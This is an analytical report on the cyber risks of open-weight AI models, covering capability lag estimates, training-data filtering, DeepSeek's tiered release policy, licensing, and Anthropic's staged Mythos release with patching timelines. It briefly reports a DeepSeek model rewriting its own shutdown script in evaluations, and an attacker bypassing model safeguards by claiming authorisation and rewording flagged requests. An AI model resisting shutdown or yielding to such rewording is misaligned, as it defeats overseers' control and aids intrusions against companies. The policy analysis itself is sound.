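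In an evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the filters on the company's servers and 12 per cent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the weights get the version without filters. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the two agreed the fee in advance.

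Limiting who may download a model is weak protection, as Meta found in 2023. That February, it offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. In March, a Stanford team turned the smallest version into a chatbot for less than $600. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public in July.

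### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to adapt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has made the most detailed public measurement of this lag for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

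AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest called for ten or more years of experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

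In the second kind of test, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no one defending them, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company.

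The open models cost less to run than Opus 4.5. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro also achieved less, but on tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time, it cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. At such low prices, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

Safeguards did little to restrict the models. V4-Pro refused tasks occasionally but inconsistently. In its summary, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed" and found that they allowed help with developing exploits. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On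 safety, it didn’t*.

Other estimates of the lag range from three months to well over a year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as comparable to Opus 4.6 in hacking, as AISI did, but comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results on the research group's two combined indexes, one for general ability and one for hacking. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated a lag from the scores of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

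| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
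| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they measure different skills. A company may concentrate on programming and neglect biology, or deliberately weaken its model at hacking, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The estimates also depend on which model is compared, and one strong release can immediately shorten the lag. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, six months behind, twice as far as Moonshot's.

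Public tests also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions ended up in the training data. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the longest range, 6 to 18 months.

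All the dated estimates measure back to the last time the best closed model was only as good as today's open one, which may be a poor guide to how long defenders will have after a sudden improvement. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and its successor scores 80 in April. An open model that scores 50 in June is four months behind by this measure. But if no open model reaches 80 until December, defenders have eight months to prepare for that ability. Closed models made some of their largest gains in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict how soon open models would match them.

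### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer who cannot supervise a model after publication can try to keep it from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful public test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion *tokens* (words and fragments of words). For some of the models, they first removed text about biological threats from the training data.

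The filter worked in two stages. A list of suspicious terms flagged documents, and a small AI model then judged whether to discard each flagged document. This saved a lot of computing, because the model read only a fraction of the data. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation that training required.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about related biology rather than asking for help with a weapon, and threw out questions that a model could answer by spotting a pattern in the options. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing. Their scores on tests of unrelated abilities did not measurably drop.

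More importantly, the filtered models resisted tampering. They still resisted learning about biological threats through up to 10,000 steps of further training on as much as 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had generally failed within a few dozen steps of such training. Those safeguards teach a model to suppress what it knows, so an adversary only has to undo the suppression, but would have to teach a filtered model the subject.

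Learning it is still possible in principle. Three hundred million tokens are only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data, so the extra training would not be expensive for a government. The adversary would also need to find suitable text, which would be a real obstacle for an amateur, though a small one for a state laboratory, because it requires some of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

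A bigger limitation is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Most models in 2026 can search the web. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model may be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues recommended combining filtering with other protections.

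Moonshot has since tried data removal on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by taking cyberattack material out of its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model therefore failed twice as many tasks as it would have otherwise, but kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. It would still be much more useful than the earlier one to someone choosing a free model for hacking.

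The two results are not directly comparable, because the models, filters and tests all differ, but data removal could plausibly work less well for hacking than for biological weapons. Knowledge about biological weapons includes obscure facts that a model is unlikely to learn from the remaining data, while a model that can find and fix mistakes in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. A developer could remove that skill only by making the model bad at programming, which many customers want it for.

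Removing attack material may also make a model less useful to network defenders, who need to understand the attacks they face. Even so, other Chinese companies are following Moonshot. Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网.

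### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Testing a model as the developer built it underestimates the danger of publishing it, because other people can train it further. OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company deliberately made its model as dangerous as it could.

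The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss to do well on biology tasks relevant to creating a threat, and let it browse the web. They trained another on hacking competitions. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with open models already available, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

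This is a demanding test, since few attackers have OpenAI's staff, computers or experience in training models. But the company could test only the methods it knew in 2025, and people who download a model can keep working on it for years as training techniques and the tools it can use improve. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it asked outside experts to comment on its method.

The comparison with o3 also has a weakness, because customers could use o3 only through a service that OpenAI could monitor. An open model with the same or somewhat less ability could help a person whom OpenAI would have refused or banned. Comparison with other open models is therefore a better measure of marginal risk, though it leads to a different problem.

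### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk policy on its website, setting out the conditions under which it would withhold weights. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed that the document was gone from the site by the next day. Copies survived on social media, but it is uncertain whether the policy stands as written.

DeepSeek's policy treats online access and published weights as separate decisions, so a model may pass for one and fail for the other. It covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. In each area, staff must determine what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, staff must repeat the tests without the safeguards that run on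 its servers. Published accounts of the policy do not mention retraining the model to make it more dangerous, which OpenAI did, so DeepSeek's test may be easier to pass.

Staff then assign the model one of three levels in each area by comparing it with the best open model and leading closed ones. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, adds that a model's overall ranking does not count. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would therefore still face the stricter rules.

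| Level | How the model compares in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below leading closed models | A check against fixed "red lines", protective measures, tests without server safeguards, committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | No publication unless the check shows a documented safety margin |

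程 (2026) gives the most detailed account of these conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. At L2, staff must prefer protective measures that keep working after release and consider releasing the model in stages. The red lines, which refer to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describe outcomes that no release should make possible, regardless of what other companies have done.

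The levels change because both benchmarks rise whenever somebody releases a better model. In the invented example below, two companies follow DeepSeek's rules and score their models on hacking ability. At the start, the best open model scores 50 and the best closed model scores 70.

| Release | Best open model before it | Best closed model | New model | Level on the day | Level by the starting benchmarks |
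|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, company A | 50 | 70 | 56 | L2 | L2 |
| 2, company B | 56 | 76 | 65 | L2 | L2 |
| 3, company A | 65 | 80 | 63 | L1 | L2 |
| 4, company B | 65 | 85 | 74 | L2 | L3 |
| 5, company A | 74 | 90 | 73 | L1 | L3 |

Neither company publishes an L3 model, but the best open score still rises from 50 to 74, higher than any closed model scored at the start. Company A's last model would have faced the strictest rules a few releases earlier, but it now needs only ordinary evaluation. Shevlane and Dafoe had this situation in mind when they advised choosing the rule one would want a whole field to follow.

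The L1 releases do little harm in the example, because a better open model is already available. The L2 releases raise the highest capability available in open models, so the red lines matter a great deal. If a red line corresponded to a score of 70, it should stop release 4. But DeepSeek relies on experts' judgement rather than numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margins for its strongest models, as ChinaTechNews points out. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had applied a red line or moved it.

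DeepSeek seems to have anticipated part of the problem. According to 程, its staff must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The policy could stop the escalation if the committee refuses a model when many small additions add up to a large one. A simpler remedy would be to keep the starting benchmarks in force for a year or more, or to require the red-line check for every model above a fixed score.

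L3, the strictest level, may rarely apply. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro was several months behind the leading closed models at hacking, so it could have reached L2 at most in that area. As long as open developers trail by that much, they can publish their best models without reaching L3.

The people who decide whether to release a model also work for DeepSeek. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. The policy requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's reputation rests largely on giving away good models, so refusing to release one would hurt the company. The first refusal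 will therefore be better evidence that DeepSeek follows the policy than the policy's wording is.

### Licences, hosting sites and cloud companies

Once the weights are public, the developer can still rely on a software licence. DeepSeek states in its policy that its licence and acceptable-use terms cover the harms it has identified. But the company publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell the work for almost any purpose. Any ban on misuse would therefore have to come from a separate document, and DeepSeek would have to show that the user had agreed to it.

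Meta's licences for Llama are stricter and forbid military use, but they do little to stop someone who ignores them. In 2024, Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said that the use was unauthorised but could do little else. It learned of the project because the researchers had published a paper about it.

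Licences work better on large companies. Meta requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama model was released to request a separate licence. Few companies are that big, and all of them have lawyers and assets that a court can reach. Terms that require a business to credit the developer or share revenue work for broadly the same reasons. These terms protect the developer's income but have little effect on dangerous use.

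Hosting sites can limit access more directly. Most people find open models on a few websites, above all the American site Hugging Face, which can delete a model or make users identify themselves before downloading it. Removing a popular model makes it harder to find for casual users, who may be a large share of those who would misuse it.

A case from 2025 shows the limits of removing models from hosting sites. Civitai, which hosted many models adapted to make images of real people, often sexual ones without consent, banned these models in May under pressure from payment companies. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). The ban probably reduced casual use, since the copies were harder to find. But people who cared about the models had kept them and only needed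 another site to host them.

A government could press both sites to remove a leading Chinese model, but the model could still be widely available. Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, and file-sharing networks don't need a hosting site.

Running a very large model is harder than downloading it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few individuals own this hardware, so many users rent machines from a cloud company or pay a company to run the model for them.

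A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can filter requests and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model does. This restores some of the control lost through publication, but only if the company chooses to use it. A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying but usually not what the model generates. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. The reporting requirement would miss the most likely kind of misuse, because someone who downloads finished weights does not need to train anything.

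The need for rented machines also declines over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, cloud companies can help control a given level of ability for about a year after it first appears.

### The American review and the models it leaves out

The strongest argument for government involvement is that models can be reviewed before their weights are published, since few controls are available afterward. A reviewer who finds a problem after release can ask the developer of a closed model to fix it, but with an open model the finding is useful mainly for warning others. The United States has a voluntary framework under which developers submit advanced models for safety review, but according to The Next Web, it leaves out open-weight models. The technology-policy scholar Mark MacCarthy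 has argued for including them.

Leaving open models out of government review also undermines the review of closed ones. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had made it pointless to argue about restricting Anthropic's most capable hacking model. If open models were catching up, one could instead conclude that a government worried enough to review closed models should also look at open ones.

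People who oppose restrictions on open models reply that a ban would mainly affect honest users. An American hospital would obey it, while a criminal would download the same file from a foreign site. The hospital may have good reasons to want an open model, which lets it keep patients' records on its own machines, adapt the model to its own work and go on using a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to weights.

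Openness can help defenders. A security team can run an open model inside a sensitive network, without the risk that a supplier will refuse to analyse an attack. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 for defence, but one company's experience is not enough to show that defenders gain more than attackers.

When this debate began, there was little evidence on the marginal risk of open models, meaning the danger they add to that from older technologies such as search engines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) concluded that existing research could not establish how large this risk was. The same year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, advised against restricting open weights for now and recommended that officials monitor the risks.

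The tests of 2026 provide better evidence, at least for hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already in Firefox's public source code but had not yet reached users. Skilled people could already do this kind of work, but the model makes it cheap, and its developer cannot cut off anyone who runs a private copy.

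This evidence supports a review more clearly than a ban. A review would do little to honest users beyond delaying them somewhat, and it would give defenders advance notice. Its reach would be limited, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that have no obligation to take part. The export controls that China drafted in October 2026 may have more influence on what those companies publish.

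However, testers do not always need a developer's cooperation. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI had published the weights. The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) came out after Moonshot offered the model online on 16 July but before its 27 July deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot left a similar gap of 12 days with K3.1 Pro. If other developers did the same, governments could test each model before anyone could download it and warn software makers and network operators of what they found. Governments would still depend on the developer to hold the weights back if the results were alarming.

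## Staged release: Claude Mythos, and the time it gave defenders

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after putting the model online. That gave testers enough time to write a warning, but it is rarely enough for software makers to fix the problems a warning describes, let alone for users to install the fixes. *Staged release*, in which the developer gives a capability to selected users first and to everyone else later or never, can give defenders more time. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so good at building exploits, the company offered it only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws.

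### A restriction that doesn't have to last

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argued in 2025 that delaying the spread of a dangerous ability is useful even if nobody can stop it. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping models with such abilities from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. Toner thought this could not work for long, because the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later, so a government would have to watch a growing number of people, with less and less success. She compared this to needing less and less uranium to build a bomb, until anyone with enough land was a suspect because ordinary soil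 contains traces of it.

Toner would treat the delay as an adaptation buffer, a time when operators of power grids could learn what attacks to expect, security companies could build the best models' abilities into their products, and governments could plan how to recover from a major attack. The buffer gets longer if developers slow the spread a little, or if someone notices earlier that the ability is coming. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm that a given level of access can do, because restrictions also block good uses and become less practical as more developers build advanced AI.

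Many owners patch slowly or never, which limits how much a buffer can help. Up to 1.7 million machines were still open to EternalBlue two years after Microsoft issued the patch, and a few months' notice would only have postponed an attack on most of them. Some of Toner's measures, such as recovery plans, don't depend on a patch, but they take longer to put in place.

Toner also admits that the buffer may be too short, or that new techniques may suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Something close to that happened in August 2026.

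### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

The two Brown University students published their full-size replication of GPT-2 in August, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the full-size original. That month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them had not published their replications, and OpenAI concluded that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible. It had also learned that people find synthetic text convincing and that such text is hard to detect. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

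The delay gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, but there was little anyone could fix in that time, because a software update can't make readers harder to fool. Staged release is better suited to a model that finds software flaws, because developers can patch those flaws before the model is widely available.

### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model. They included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

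Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the first results. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. It withheld most details because publishing a flaw before users have the patch would help attackers.

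Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and for these scans it published figures for each stage. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, sent an open-source security mailing list the number of vulnerabilities reported by 22 May. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted again when Project Glasswing was almost five months old.

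| Flaws in open-source projects, all severities | 22 May | Almost five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last cell has two numbers because Anthropic's dashboard shows 421 fixes and its detailed ledger shows only 202. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, could not reconcile them. By either count, maintainers had fixed less than a fifth of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had reported about a tenth of those the model had found. At the average pace of those five months, reporting the rest would take nearly four years.

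In May Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public. That explanation mostly no longer applied by the second count. Even if every fix on the dashboard was for a flaw reported by 22 May, at least two thirds of those flaws were apparently still open about three months later. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, in which case the true share still open would be lower.

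The delay occurs because a person has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a patch. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The model also overrates the severity of flaws. Where Garrity could compare ratings, it had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, but the maintainers agreed that only 51.3 per cent were. The backlog is therefore less serious than its size suggests, though someone still has to read it to find the roughly half of flaws that are dangerous.

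Companies that repair their own code are much faster because they don't have to persuade a stranger to accept the fix. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### More to deny attackers than to give defenders

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two skills conflated in the announcement.

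Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws than older models. At 21 large organisations, reports of high and critical flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the partners had just received a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then reported five flaws, of which one was real and minor. The lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview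 found more than the earlier tools had.

If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mattered more for what it kept from attackers than for what it gave defenders. Attackers need a working exploit, and Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at building them, while defenders mainly need to find and fix the flaw. A working exploit also helps defenders by proving that the flaw is real, so reviewers don't waste time on a false alarm. Because everyone was short of reviewers, that may have been the most useful thing the partners got.

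### How long the lead lasted

The best common measure is "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI also used to test open models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the version Glasswing's partners used succeeded in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5, from the same month, succeeded in 3 of 10.

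A competitor matched the early version within weeks. People who concluded from this that Mythos Preview was nothing special were comparing the wrong version, but this one test can't establish which model was better. If two models were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, a given one of them would lead by at least six to three almost a fifth of the time. Epoch AI's index, which draws on many tests, is better evidence that GPT-5.5 was behind.

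Anthropic itself ended the exclusive period for closed models. In its May update, it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. An American export order soon suspended both Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. By 23 July, when UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

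It is hard to say how much those safeguards achieve, because a criminal can send exactly the same request as a hired tester. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two older closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions they flagged a total of ten violations, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Anthropic has since tightened its checks, but no filter can determine what a customer intends.

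Open models took longer. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's code, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried it. Baptista and Chen noted that the announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, and quoted an observer who knew of no earlier Chinese laboratory that had publicly delayed weights for safety. Z.AI then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

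In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Anthropic's protected models.

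Whether GLM-5.3 fully equals Mythos Preview depends on the test and on the date one counts back from. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from October, when Epoch AI published the figure, gives March or April. An open model seems to have come near Mythos Preview in a little under five months, but it has not been shown that one had matched it by then.

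According to the developer's page, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.2 had been available to download since June. This is very nearly the failure Toner had warned of, in which the dangerous advance comes from a better way of training a model already in circulation. Tracking who had the strongest weights would have given no warning of it.

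### Time to match against time to patch

From 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, around 28 August, defenders had about 143 days. If a partner found a flaw on the first day and reported it at once, the software's maker would still have had to write a patch. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, though that average can include only patched flaws. The disclosure programme that Lbath and colleagues studied had medians of 96 to 119 days. Owners then have to install the patch. For this step, the table uses the same halving times as for EternalBlue, 27 days for silent updates and 41 for manual ones.

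| Speed of the fix | Unpatched on 9 June (Fable 5) | Unpatched on 28 August (GLM-5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in 14 days, silent updates | 28% | 4% |
| Patch in 14 days, manual updates | 44% | 11% |
| Patch in 96 days, manual updates | 100% | 45% |
| Patch in 119 days, manual updates | 100% | 67% |
| Maker never told | 100% | 100% |

Five months was therefore long enough for a browser maker with automatic updates, but much too short for a volunteer project whose users update by hand. About nine in ten of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software belong in the last row. Z.AI's two-week delay would have been long enough to write a typical patch, if everything went well, but would have left no time to install it.

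Nathan Lambert, the Allen Institute researcher who doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3, thinks people overrated the danger. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been public from April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. At the end of the month, after a run of alarming flaws, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous.

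His observation does count against the most dramatic predictions made in April. But when GLM-5.3 came out, the largest software makers had already spent nearly five months repairing their products, so the absence of a disaster in September is little evidence of what would have followed a release in April. A month is also a short time to judge by, since thieves used Coruna almost two years after Apple's patch.

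### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Adaptation is supposed to work this way, except that news of the flaws got out before the fixes were released.

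TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes the fear that attackers with AI would build an exploit before site owners could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that there were no reports of mass attacks.

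Staged release limits who can use the model, but every flaw the model finds is another secret to keep, and the people who know about it are harder to control than the model's users. The finder knows first, then the maintainers, then perhaps the companies that distribute the software, and any of them can accidentally reveal a hint. A rumour used to be of limited value to most criminals because they still had to find the flaw themselves. Now they can use a model to search the part of the program that the rumour mentions.

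A published fix can also reveal the vulnerability it repairs. In an experiment by Lee (2026), described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, GLM-5.3 built exploits from Firefox's published fixes. One of them could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit that page, which takes some effort but is well within the abilities of a criminal gang.

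WannaCry's victims had 59 days between the patch and the attack. In October, the operators of large websites evidently thought they might have less than a day. They could protect themselves only because they had staff who could restrict a site at short notice. A dentist with a website and no technical staff probably heard about the problem later, if at all.

### Who gets in first

Choosing early users is a compromise between protecting more people and keeping access under control. Anthropic began with the companies whose software the most people depend on, so a single fix at Microsoft or Apple reached users everywhere. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. This was eight weeks after the first group and one week before the general release of Fable 5, so the newcomers had little time to use their early access.

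Early access also has commercial value. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Rival banks outside the programme faced the same criminals with weaker tools. A private company thus decided which firms would be safer for a few months, and those left out might reasonably object, even if they could not suggest a better list of partners.

The omission of small software makers is harder to fix. NotPetya's attackers got in through a Ukrainian tax program that few people outside the country had heard of, and no list of the world's most important software would have included its maker. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects mostly received Glasswing's findings rather than its tools. Johnston (2026), writing for a security company, raises concerns about who has access and about the extra work for teams that were already stretched. Anthropic has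 paid for some help with sorting reports. On request, it also sends maintainers raw findings without checking them first, and it had sent 1,129 of these by 22 May. In June OpenAI started a similar programme, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits.

Governments also benefited unequally. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic promised in its May update to expand the project with "US and allied governments", but did not specify which governments count as allied. Countries outside that group still benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody in Glasswing had a reason to examine the tax or hospital software that only those countries use. Those countries may also suspect that a government with early access will keep some of the flaws it finds secret and use them for spying, as the NSA did with the flaw behind EternalBlue.

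### Guarding the weights

The partners used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service, so none of them had the model's weights. Anthropic could close a partner's account if someone stole the login, but if someone stole the weights, defenders would immediately lose their head start over the thief and anyone the thief shared them with. Anthropic might not know about the theft, in which case it would keep advising defenders as though they had months left.

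*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND Corporation, 2024) defines five security levels by which attackers a laboratory could probably keep out. The budgets are rough guides to what each kind of attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker working alone | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
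| SL4 | A leading intelligence service in a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

A model that is months ahead of its rivals at breaking into computers is an obvious target for the attackers in the last two rows. RAND thought laboratories could not reach the highest level without help from national-security agencies.

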